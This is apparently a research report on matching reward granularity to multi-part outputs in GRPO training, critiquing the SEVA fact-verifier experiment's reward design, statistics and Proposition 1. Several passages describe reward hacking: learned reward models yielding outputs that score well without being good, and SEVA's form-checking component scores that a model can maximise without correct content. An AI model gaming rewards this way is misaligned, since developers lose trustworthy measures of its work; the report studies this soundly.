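# Matching Reward Granularity to the Structure of Multi-Part Model Outputs

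## How a model is rewarded for an output with several parts

Reward granularity is the level of detail at which a reward separates good work from bad in a model's output. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output, a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives it a numerical reward, and a training update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers now apply the same method to outputs with several parts that can each be right or wrong, such as a diagnosis with its treatment plan, a legal memo or a list of faults in a piece of software. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) experimented with one such output, a structured report on whether a document supports a claim, and drew the general principle that "reward granularity must match output granularity". This principle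 can mean several things, and evidence for one reading does not necessarily support the others.

### A code review with three findings

Suppose a programmer submits a change to the payment page of an online shop, and a language model reviews it before it goes live. The code has three faults. A loop skips the last item in the basket, so the customer never pays for it. A database query includes whatever text the customer typed, which lets an attacker type in commands. The program also opens a log file and never closes it. A good review reports each fault as a finding with a location (file and line), an explanation of what goes wrong and a proposed fix. The review ends with a recommendation to merge the change or hold it back.

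A component is any part of an output that a grader can check separately, so three findings with three fields each make nine components. Suppose a review gets seven of them right. Its fix for the database query still lets some attacks through, and it gives the wrong line for the log file. It correctly recommends holding the change back. What reward should it get?

- A binary outcome reward is 1 or 0 for the whole output and rests on one final check. If the check is whether the recommendation is correct, this review gets 1.
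- An all-or-nothing reward is 1 only if every component is correct, so the review gets 0.
- Partial credit rises with the number or weight of correct components. With nine equal weights the review gets 7/9, or about 0.78.

The binary outcome reward is weak here because it would also give 1 to a review with three invented faults, as long as that review recommended holding the change back. A model that chose between the two recommendations at random would get 1 half the time.

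### From rewards to an update

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each one at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different outputs on different attempts. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling several outputs, grading them, and adjusting the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better outputs more probable.

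To decide which outputs count as better, the program needs a baseline. In Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used algorithm, a second model of roughly the same size estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and takes the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt as the baseline. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

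$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage measures how far an output lies above or below its group, in units of the group's own spread. Group sizes vary: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, used 16.

For example, if three of eight reviews of the payment page recommend holding the change back and five recommend merging it, the binary outcome reward is 1 for each of the three and 0 for each of the five. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The three successes are 0.625 above the mean and the five failures are 0.375 below it, so the average squared deviation is (3 × 0.3906 + 5 × 0.1406) / 8 = 0.2344, and the standard deviation is √0.2344 = 0.484. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage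 of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29 and each failure an advantage of −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three successful reviews and lowers the probability of those in the other five, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

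*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) sets the two safeguards aside and proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a contrast, which is the average direction that favours the correct outputs minus the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. With k successes among G outputs, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For eight outputs it peaks at 0.5 when four succeed, so the group with three successes is close to the maximum. It is zero when none or all of the eight succeed, because every output then has the same reward and GRPO has nothing to compare. Two popular variants change this part of the calculation. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which would leave advantages of +0.625 and −0.375 in the example, and DAPO discards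 groups in which every output has the same reward.

Standard GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage. If the review with seven correct components is among the three successes, all of its tokens get +1.29, including those for the wrong line number and the leaky fix. If one of the five failures describes all three faults perfectly but recommends merging, its correct findings get the same −0.77 as its bad recommendation. Some of this noise averages out over thousands of groups if good findings and good recommendations tend to occur together. If they don't, the reward does little to improve the model's findings.

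### Three meanings of granularity

A designer can make the reward for the code review finer by changing how many values it can take, how the grader measures the components, or which tokens each score affects. The designer can change any one of these without changing the others.

An outcome reward can take more than two values. If the review chooses among three recommendations (merge, merge after small repairs, or hold back), a binary reward gives 1 for the correct choice and 0 for anything else. A graded version gives 0.5 for a recommendation one place away from the correct one. The third value can be enough to break a tie within a group. The grader still makes a single check, the findings still don't affect the reward, and every token still gets the same advantage.

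The way an output is measured can change without changing the reward scale. A strict grader that gives 1 only to a flawless review can read the text once and reach a single verdict, or it can use component scoring, marking each of the nine fields 1 or 0 and multiplying the marks. Either way, the reward is 0 or 1 and applies to the same tokens, so the two methods produce exactly the same training if the grader makes no mistakes. Component scoring also gives the developer a record of the separate marks. The developer can use it to see, for example, that the model locates faults well but proposes poor fixes, and can later choose a different aggregation rule, the formula that combines component scores into one reward.

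Credit placement is the choice of which tokens a score reinforces or discourages. The designer can keep the binary check on the recommendation but apply the advantage only to the recommendation's tokens. The measurement is unchanged, but the tokens in the findings are no longer reinforced or discouraged based on a recommendation they may not have influenced. A design that scores nine fields separately and applies each score only to its own field's tokens changes both measurement and placement, so an experiment comparing it with a single binary reward can't show which change caused a difference in results.

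Published work uses the term "reward granularity" for different combinations of these choices. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), uses it for the difference between scoring a whole response and each reasoning step. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, by Shan and Shao (2026), applies it to the criteria of a rubric, a list of points that a grader uses to mark an output. In its basic formula, the grader scores each criterion separately and the training program adds the weighted scores into one reward. The scoring is fine-grained, but ordinary GRPO would still spread the total evenly over the output.

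The term "process reward" is even more confusing. It usually means a reward for intermediate reasoning steps, but Yuan and colleagues use it for what this report calls component scoring. They score five aspects of the output, including the reasoning, and combine the scores into one number. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) do check reasoning steps in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, but their process reward is the share of correct steps, which is also one number for the whole output. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as providing a reward at every step, and outcome supervision as revealing only the total for the complete sequence. By these definitions, a sum of step scores given at the end is outcome supervision.

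### Components and steps

The findings in a code review are independent of each other. A mistake in the finding about a loop does not make the finding about a database query less accurate, and the findings could be put in any order. In a mathematical solution, step five uses the result of step four, so an early error can make every later step wrong.

Labelling methods for mathematics depend on that chain. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had annotators mark the first step with a major mistake, then labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) supervised its model only up to the first incorrect step. Either rule would fit the code review poorly. If the first finding had a wrong line number, the first rule would label the two good findings after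 it incorrect, and the second would exclude them from supervision. The step-level form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* would also fit poorly, because it sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. Early steps shape later ones in a proof, but in the review this sum would add the third finding's reward to the advantage of the first finding's tokens.

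Components can also be easier to identify than reasoning steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers abandoned step-level reward models partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. In a code review, the required format determines where each finding begins and ends, although judging whether the finding is correct can still be hard.

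One output can also mix the two structures. Within a single finding, the fix depends on the explanation, and a fix for a fault that does not exist is worthless however well written. The parts matter to users in different ways. A student who only needs the final number in a calculation can ignore the steps, but a programmer who receives a correct "hold back" verdict with three useless findings still has to do the review.

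### Process and outcome supervision in mathematics

Most of the evidence on fine and coarse feedback comes from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared the two on grade-school word problems and found similar rates of wrong final answers but larger differences in the reasoning. Among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers made at least one faulty step in 12.4% of cases, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. Reinforcement learning against a reward model (a model that predicts correctness) trained on final-answer labels lowered this to 5.5%, so coarse labels carried more information about the steps than one might expect. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, then collected 800,000 step labels on harder problems. Liu and colleagues report that the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct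 solution for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final outcomes. The test measured how well the reward models chose among finished solutions, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote those solutions.

In 2025, evidence from training favoured simple rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with rule-based rewards. Even this standard case of outcome reward added two scores together, one for the accuracy of the final answer and one for its format. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether for outcomes or for steps, because training against them tends to produce outputs that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

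Results from 2026 have reopened the question without settling it. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports higher average accuracy in mathematics than outcome-only GRPO, with reasoning up to 34% shorter. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a similar advantage for models that analyse data, where the outcome-only run stopped improving after about 200 training steps. Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model that reached 63.7% accuracy with their step-based reward, compared with 53.8% with the outcome reward. Yet on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's reasoning traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract that step rewards improve the reasoning.

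The two kinds of supervision are also becoming harder to separate. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader that learns to judge individual steps even though its training reward depends only on whether it predicts the final outcome correctly. *VeriGate* (2026) states that outcome rewards from a trustworthy checker are reliable but sparse, while learned step rewards are denser but easier to exploit, a trade-off behind much of this work. Liu and colleagues conclude that step-level reward models generally help choose among finished solutions, but that the need for them in reinforcement learning "remains under debate".

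## The claim and the experiment behind it

Yuan and colleagues expect their principle to hold for any reinforcement learning task "with multi-component generation". They also call component scoring a prerequisite for applying GRPO to structured output, which implies that a coarser reward would fail altogether. In the abstract of the paper's workshop version, they claim only that component scoring is "not optional" for their own verifier.

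The principle becomes a different claim under each meaning of granularity:

- If granularity means the number of values a reward can take, an output with several parts needs a reward with more than two values.
- If it means the detail of the measurement, the grader has to score each component separately, whatever the training program does with the scores afterwards.
- If it means credit placement, each score has to reinforce or discourage only the tokens of its own component.

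The experiment changes both the number of values and the detail of the measurement. It doesn't change the placement, because ordinary GRPO spreads the summed score over every token. If the principle required each score to act only on its own component, the successful run would violate it. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward that does meet this requirement. Its model adds, drops and links pieces of evidence from a long text before it answers. The training program compares each action only with actions of the same type in the group, and applies the resulting advantage only to the tokens that make up the action.

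### The verifier and its reward

The verifier receives a claim and a source document and decides whether the source supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that 60% of participants significantly improved, and the source mentions only that 60% of subjects showed improvement. The verifier writes a report with four parts:

- The evidence alignments pair phrases in the claim with phrases in the source. Here "60% of participants" matches "60% of subjects", and "significantly improved" has no counterpart.
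- The reasoning chain judges each part of the claim in turn and explains the judgment.
- The label is "Attributable" or "Not Attributable", with a confidence between 0 and 1. Here it is "Not Attributable", with a confidence of 0.85.
- The error diagnosis, which only unsupported claims need, names one of six error types and suggests a fix. Here the type is scope inflation and the fix is to remove "significantly".

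The report is in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read.

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, on 4,992 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had written. They then ran GRPO for about 350 steps on 4,500 prompts, with eight reports per group. The reward for each report was

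$$R = w_f R_f + w_a R_a + w_c R_c + w_l R_l + w_d R_d + R_{\text{cal}}$$

where the five weighted scores cover format, alignment, chain, label and diagnosis. Format, alignment and chain together carry 70% of the weight, and label and diagnosis carry 30%. The last term concerns calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. It adds 0.15 times the stated confidence if the label is correct and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence if it is wrong. A report with the wrong label but perfect scores for format, alignment and chain gets between 0.55 and 0.70, and a report with perfect scores throughout gets at least 1.00.

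The comparison run used a binary reward and kept every other setting the same. Only reports that had the correct label and parsed as valid JSON received a 1, and about 37% of the fine-tuned model's sampled reports met both conditions. The alignments, chain and diagnosis did not affect the reward as long as the report parsed.

### Results on ClearFacts

The main test set is ClearFacts, which *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) created from existing fact-verification data by correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous items. It has 1,590 claims, of which 53.8% are attributable. The main measure is F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the verifier is correct when it assigns that label with how many of the claims that deserve the label it finds. The F1 figures here are averages over the two labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

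| Training | F1 | Alignment score | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 64.9 | 0.917 | 72% |
| Component scores, weights 90/10 | 67.2 | 0.998 | 100% |
| Component scores, weights 70/30 | 69.0 | 0.997 | 100% |
| Component scores, weights 50/50 | 68.1 | 0.985 | 98% |
| Component scores, weights 30/70 | 66.8 | 0.945 | 85% |
| Binary reward | below 65 | below 0.92 | about 72% |

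In each pair of weights, the first number is the share for format, alignment and chain. With the 70/30 split, the verifier scored within a point of GPT-4o-mini, which reached 69.8 without training for the task. With the binary reward, nothing improved in 350 steps, and the average reward rose only from 0.38 to 0.41. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to groups in which nearly all reports receive the same reward.

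The paper lists the binary run as the 0/100 end of the sweep, but the two rewards differ because the outcome part of the formula includes the diagnosis score, which takes several values. A true 0/100 run would reward only the label and the diagnosis, and it might well have learned something. Among the four component-scored runs, valid format falls to 85% when the weight on format, alignment and chain falls to 30%. The F1 differences are weaker evidence of a pattern because the three highest scores lie within 1.8 points of each other.

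The gain over the fine-tuned model is larger than chance in the choice of test claims would explain. The 95% confidence interval is 62.4 to 67.3 before reinforcement learning and 66.5 to 71.4 after it. These intervals overlap slightly, but a paired comparison on the same claims gives a gain of 4.1 points, with an interval of 1.95 to 6.21. The intervals don't account for randomness in training. A second run with a different random seed could give a different result, and Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs for either reward.

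*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a comparison that did include repeats, with three random seeds for each of three rewards. The experiment used a small model that searches for answers to questions. A reward for exact matches alone came last with every seed, even when the researchers counted only exact matches. The gains came with a graded reward for word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. This is good evidence that a reward with more than two values can help. But the model's answer has only one part, so the benefit can't come from matching the reward to the number of parts.

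On smaller samples from other test sets, the component reward raised F1 by 8.6 points on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, and by 10.6 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. F1 fell by 2.6 points on HaluEval, a set of machine-written answers, although that drop could be due to chance. The reported results for the binary reward cover only ClearFacts. A seven-billion-parameter version of the verifier reached 68.5 on ClearFacts with supervised fine-tuning alone, so increasing the model's size helped about as much as reinforcement learning did.

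### What the component scores measure

The scoring formulas in the paper's appendix mostly check whether the verifier has filled in the report. Each alignment earns 0.3 for a phrase from the claim, 0.3 for a phrase from the source or the entry "not found", 0.2 for a permitted status, and 0.1 for each phrase of acceptable length. The formula doesn't compare the two phrases. In the example about the 60% of participants, the verifier could pair "significantly improved" with "60% of subjects", mark the pair as a match and receive the full 1.0, which is as much as the correct entry, "not found", can earn.

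The chain score works in a similar way. A step earns 0.3 for a permitted judgment, 0.3 for an explanation of length 10 or more, 0.2 for a source quotation of length 5 or more, and 0.2 for naming a part of the claim. Chains also earn a bonus that grows with the number of steps, up to three. A step with an irrelevant quotation and a wrong judgment gets the same score as a sound one. For an unsupported claim, the diagnosis score gives 0.6 for naming any of the six error types and 0.4 for a fix of length 10 or more, so "temporal shift" earns as much as the correct diagnosis. The correct label does affect this score, because it determines whether the report should contain a diagnosis.

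The "alignment quality" of 0.997 is therefore the score the verifier was trained to maximise. It shows that the verifier learned to fill in the alignment fields, not that the phrases correspond. The chain score, which rose from 0.917 to 0.995, has the same weakness. Yuan and colleagues attribute the verifier's large lead over GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA to the chain score, which they say forces the verifier to ground every step in the source. But any sufficiently long text counts as a quotation in the formula, and the fine-tuned model already led GPT-4o-mini by 23.5 points before it received any chain scores.

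A grader can check evidence more directly if the training data contain the right answers. *Veri-R1* (2025) presents a claim verifier that searches for passages and cites them. Its main version also has three billion parameters. The evidence reward is the number of correctly cited passages divided by the number of passages that appear in either the model's list or the reference list. If the reference list has two passages and the model cites both plus an irrelevant one, the reward is 2/3. The quality of the cited evidence kept improving with this reward, but without it, quality rose for about 40 training steps and then declined. This result supports scoring a component separately when the score depends on whether the component is correct.

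### A bias towards "Not Attributable"

Reinforcement learning made the verifier more likely to reject claims. It accepted 25.4% of unsupported claims, down from 38.5%, but it rejected 35.9% of supported claims, up from 31.8%. In one case, the source described a regulation meant to lower greenhouse gas output. The verifier rejected the claim that the policy aimed to reduce emissions, on the grounds that "emissions" is broader than "greenhouse gas output".

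Yuan and colleagues trace the bias to the diagnosis score, and the formula shows how it could arise. For a supported claim, the score is 1.0 if the report contains no error diagnosis and 0.3 if it contains one. For an unsupported claim, a diagnosis with any permitted error type and a long enough fix gets 1.0, and an empty one gets 0. If the claim has probability p of being supported, the verifier's expected score is 0.3p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.7p with such a diagnosis and p without one. The two are equal at p = 1/1.7, or about 0.59, so rejecting a claim that is 55% likely to be supported still earns a higher expected diagnosis score than accepting it. The label score favours the more probable label, so the two scores together put the threshold between 0.50 and 0.59.

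A binary reward for the correct label would not create this bias, because it treats the two labels alike. But the bias doesn't explain all of the gain in F1, because the average of the verifier's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims also rose, from 64.9% to 69.4%. A shift towards rejection alone would have lowered accuracy on supported claims about as much as it raised accuracy on unsupported ones.

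### The missing control

Most of the component scores check form, so the experiment largely compares rewarding correct labels with rewarding both correct labels and complete forms. The binary reward gave 0 both to reports that failed to parse and to well-formed reports with the wrong label. The obvious control is a binary reward for the label plus a simple, separate reward for valid format. If that run reached an F1 of 69, the alignment, chain and diagnosis scores would have added nothing to label accuracy.

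The control is a common recipe that *DeepSeek-R1* and *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) both use. *VisExMEM* (2026), which deals with claims about images, describes a version with groups of eight and rewards of +1 for a correct decision, −1 for an incorrect one and −1.25 for an invalid output. A second control could reward format alone, as *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) does to check that its method teaches more than formatting. The GRPO run for the verifier took about 16 GPU-hours, so either control would take little compute.

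How much format could have contributed to the gain depends on how the evaluation treated malformed reports. Yuan and colleagues write that 28% of the fine-tuned model's reports failed to parse, but their example of a malformed report has a readable label and lacks only the alignments and the chain. If the evaluation program still read the labels of such reports, better formatting did not directly raise F1, and the gain reflects better labels. If the program assigned a default label, that label would be right about half the time. The fine-tuned model's overall accuracy of 65.2% would then mean that its accuracy on well-formed reports was (0.652 − 0.28 × 0.5) / 0.72 = 0.71. That is slightly higher than the 69.6% it reached after reinforcement learning, so format could explain the entire gain.

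The program may also have counted every malformed report as wrong. For that case *Learning on the Job* (2025) provides a lower bound on how much a model's underlying answers have improved:

$$\text{improvement} \geq P(\text{accurate}_T) - \frac{P(\text{accurate}_0)}{P(\text{well-formed}_0)}$$

Here 0 marks the start of training and T the end. The bound assumes that a malformed output is no more likely to rest on correct reasoning than a well-formed one. For the verifier, the bound is 0.696 − 0.652/0.72 = −0.21. Because it is negative, it doesn't establish whether the verifier really improved.

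The labels do seem to have improved during training, because F1 kept rising until step 350, while the format and alignment scores levelled off by about step 150. The label score can explain the later rise in F1 and format hardly can, but the missing control would also include a label score.

### A similar verifier with the control

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an eight-billion-parameter verifier that writes an explanation and then a label. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1, for the label, the format and the explanation. The explanation scores 1 if a second, untrained model reaches the correct label after reading it. The paper also trains a version without the explanation score, so the reward covers only label and format, a combination the SEVA experiment lacks.

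| Training | F1 | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| With label and format rewards | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| With label, format and explanation rewards | 86.4 | 90.4 |

F1 is an average over 12 datasets. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only when the verifier's label was correct. Label and format rewards alone accounted for 3.1 of the 3.8 points gained in F1, but only 0.9 of the 6.6 gained in explanation quality. So a coarse reward did train a model with a two-part output, but it mainly improved the part that the reward checked. This fits the principle that a reward should depend on every part of the output that the developer wants to improve, which is more modest than the principle Yuan and colleagues propose.

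The comparison is limited because the model is larger than SEVA's and its output is simpler than a SEVA report. Si and colleagues also tested the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without further training. It averaged 73.3, higher than the 69.0 of the finished SEVA verifier, which started from the same model. Both tests used the same cleaned-up collection of data, but with different prompts and ways of averaging. The gap could mean that fine-tuning on structured reports made the labels less accurate and that reinforcement learning then recovered part of the loss.

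Adding a format reward can also hurt performance. *MEM1* (2025) trained an agent to mark its notes, search queries and answers with tags. With a reward for the outcome alone, the agent answered 70.9% of two-part questions exactly. When training also penalised incorrect tags and ended the turn after a mistake, the agent learned faster but finished at 46.6%. The paper's tentative explanation is that the penalty discouraged the agent from exploring better strategies. A thorough test of the SEVA claim would therefore need a working run with the outcome reward alone as well as the run with a format reward.

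### What the general argument assumes

Extending the result from one fact verifier to every output with several parts requires several premises:

- Under a binary reward, the outputs in a group receive the same score so often that training stalls. Yuan and colleagues offer a proof of this, and their binary run is their evidence for it.
- A sum of component scores ranks the outputs in the right order. It isn't enough for the rewards to differ, because a group can also contain misleading differences, as when a complete report with the wrong label outscores an incomplete one with the right label.
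- One total for the whole output tells the model enough about its parts. The SEVA reward relies on this.
- The component scores measure quality and continue to do so as the model learns to raise them. In one mathematics experiment in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), step scores from a fixed reward model led the trained model to stop putting its answers in the required box. Accuracy fell to 4.3%, and adding an outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse.
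- The components are independent enough to score and weight separately. Yuan and colleagues describe theirs as parallel, but in a SEVA report the need for a diagnosis depends on the label, and a useful fix depends on the diagnosis.
- Other tasks resemble fact verification in the respects that matter. Each SEVA report has a label that a program can compare with a reference. A code review or a legal memo may have no single reference answer, and its most important component may be one that the model failed to write.

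## Whether an all-or-nothing reward leaves nothing to learn from

The first premise of the general argument is that a binary reward produces too many uninformative groups, where every output receives the same reward. How often this happens depends on the model's success rate and can be calculated. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

### Many components, few perfect outputs

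Suppose an output has K components, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. All K are right with probability p^K, so an all-or-nothing reward is 1 with probability q = p^K. A group of G outputs is uninformative if all of them succeed or all of them fail, which has probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write programs for graphics chips, gives the same formula. In its example, the model succeeds 6% of the time, so about 61% of groups of eight attempts are uninformative.

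For a model that gets each component right 80% of the time, the results are:

| Components | Chance that all are right | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 64 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% | almost none |
| 10 | 11% | 40% | less than 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% | 48% |

This central part of the argument is sound. With 20 components and an all-or-nothing reward, a fairly competent model gets no feedback from nine out of ten groups of eight outputs, because all eight get the same reward. If the reward were the share of correct components, all eight would tie in only about one group in 100,000.

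The assumption of independence matters a lot. Suppose the model gets each component right 95% of the time on half the prompts and 65% of the time on the other half. The average is still 80%, but the chance of getting all 20 components right rises from 1.2% to 18%, with nearly all of those successes on the easier prompts. The share of uninformative groups falls from 91% to 51%. Multiplying average accuracies therefore tends to overstate how often groups are uninformative when some prompts are much easier than others.

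Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward gives the direction and size of the ideal update. Its size is at most the standard deviation of the reward, raised to the power 2/3, times a factor that depends on the model and the length of the output. If nearly all of the model's outputs for a prompt earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is poor. The researchers found many such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, using the older models GPT-2 and T5.

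Their theorem depends only on the spread of the rewards, so it applies to graded rewards as well as binary ones. A binary reward with success rate q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is at most 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.11 in the 20-component case and 0.48 at the success rate of 0.37 that Yuan and colleagues report for their verifier.

### Proposition 1

Yuan and colleagues present their own version as Proposition 1. For a binary reward with success probability q, they give the expected variance of the rewards in a group of size G as G/(G − 1) × q(1 − q). They state that the advantages and the gradient go to zero as q approaches 0 or 1, whatever the group size.

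Yuan and colleagues' variance formula is slightly wrong. Their proof uses the sample variance, which divides the squared deviations by G − 1, and its expected value is exactly q(1 − q). At q = 0.37 this is 0.23, not the 0.27 they report, but the difference is harmless. The larger problem is that 0.37 is not close to 0 or 1. If every prompt had that success rate, the share of uninformative groups of eight would be 0.37⁸ + 0.63⁸, or about 2.5%. The true rate may be higher. They also write that 28% of reports fail to parse and about 35% of the rest have the wrong label, which implies a success rate of 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.47 and only 0.9% uninformative groups.

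They describe a typical group as one in which five to seven of the eight reports score 0, so it has one to three successes and is informative. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that with binary rewards, if a share s of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each failure gets −√(s/(1 − s)). One diagram in the SEVA paper shows a group with two successes in eight and gives the advantages as about ±0.04. By the formula, each success gets √3 = +1.73 and each failure −0.58, or +1.62 and −0.54 with the sample standard deviation. The formula also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, but it would have to be about 18 to reduce 1.73 to 0.04.

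The training log in the paper has the same problem. Under the binary reward, it lists advantages ranging from −0.15 to +0.12 at the start and from −0.05 to +0.04 at the end. In any group of eight with both successes and failures, at least one output has an advantage more than 0.9 away from zero, so the extremes should be far larger if the log covered even one such group, and exactly zero if it covered none. Under the component reward, the log starts at ±2.47, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight with the sample standard deviation. The two halves of the log therefore probably don't measure the same thing. If the training program really used advantages of 0.04, it didn't follow its own formula, and the stall could be due to a fault in the program rather than the reward.

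Advantages can bunch near zero when training succeeds, but the SEVA run does not fit that pattern. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how most groups become almost entirely correct as a model improves, so the many successes get small positive advantages and the few failures get increasingly large negative ones. A single failure in a group of eight gets −2.65. In the SEVA run, the average reward stayed at about 0.4, and the most negative reported advantage moved closer to zero.

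The proof has another gap. Its bound on the size of each advantage is 1 divided by the standard deviation, and the gradient is supposed to disappear because the standard deviation fell to about 0.05. But that bound grows as the standard deviation shrinks, so at 0.05 it allows advantages of up to 20.

The p^K calculation hardly applies to the SEVA comparison. The binary reward there does not depend on the content of the alignments, chain or diagnosis, so it is not all-or-nothing. Adding components would lower the success rate only by giving the model more chances to break the format.

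### Prompts that always succeed or always fail

The best argument for the paper's explanation is that an average success rate of 0.37 can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose the verifier succeeds 95% of the time on 36% of the prompts and 5% of the time on the rest. The average is still 0.37, but 66% of the groups are uninformative. If the verifier always succeeded or always failed on each prompt, the model would learn nothing from any group. This is plausible for a task with two labels, because a model may give the same verdict on a claim every time.

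Yuan and colleagues report a standard deviation within groups of about 0.05 by the end of training. The smallest non-zero standard deviation for eight binary rewards is 0.33, which occurs when there is exactly one success or one failure. If 0.05 is an average over groups, at least 85% of the groups must have been uninformative.

Malformed reports make so high a share of uninformative groups harder to explain. Suppose the verifier always gives a claim the same label, but 28% of its reports fail to parse at random. On a claim it labels correctly, all eight reports parse only 0.72⁸ = 7% of the time, so the other 93% of groups contain both successes and failures. An average success rate of 0.37 would mean that the verifier labels about 51% of claims correctly, and about 52% of all groups would be uninformative. The remaining 48% would reward valid format, yet the share of correctly formatted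 reports stayed at about 72% under the binary reward. The defence therefore holds only if malformed reports are also predictable from the prompt. Yuan and colleagues assume the opposite when they defend the component reward, arguing that format errors keep the scores within a group different.

The model also changed under the binary reward, although the paper states that it never updated. In the log, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell from 0.20 to 0.14. This means the updates were not zero, but it doesn't show that the model was learning anything useful.

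Counting the successes for each prompt would show whether the defence is right. If it is, most groups would contain none or eight. If instead every prompt had a success rate of 0.37, about 73% of groups would contain two, three or four. Separate counts for labels and parsing would show which of them was fixed. The training program already computes these rewards, so recording them takes almost no extra work. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), on models that operate phone apps, includes a record of this kind, a plot of the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's rewards before and after training. The prompts are widely spread at first, but after training many of them cluster where nearly every attempt succeeds.

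He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, turned the count into a single measure, the share of groups whose rewards have practically no spread. They trained six models on mathematics with binary rewards and groups of eight, and between 28% and 45% of the groups were uninformative by this measure. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose for all six, so uninformative groups at these rates don't stop a model from learning. One model improved from 31.8% to 58.6% even though 24.8% of its groups were all wrong and 15.2% all right. However, all six got worse at GSM8K, an easier set of school problems.

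Uninformative groups seem to slow learning. Across 245 training runs, their share in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size, group size and problem difficulty, which can affect accuracy in other ways, so lost feedback may not explain the whole relationship.

### Larger groups

Larger groups are less likely to be uninformative at any fixed success rate between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that larger groups don't help, which they attribute to nearly uniform scores rather than too few samples. With 20 components, increasing the group from 8 to 64 lowers the share of uninformative groups from 91% to 48%. With 10 components, it almost eliminates them. He and colleagues also found that larger groups lowered this share in practice, with diminishing returns, and judged six to eight outputs the best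 compromise with cost.

A better argument against larger groups is that they use samples that could go to other prompts. Instead of sampling one group of 64, a developer can sample groups of 8 for eight different prompts. With 20 components, the eight small groups include 0.71 informative ones on average, whereas the single large group is informative with probability 0.52. Both options produce the same expected number of perfect outputs, about 0.74. A larger group makes each prompt more likely to produce a learning signal, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of samples needed to find a perfect output. If the model has no realistic chance of success on a prompt, even the largest practical group is unlikely to contain one.

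### Warm-up, easier prompts and discarded groups

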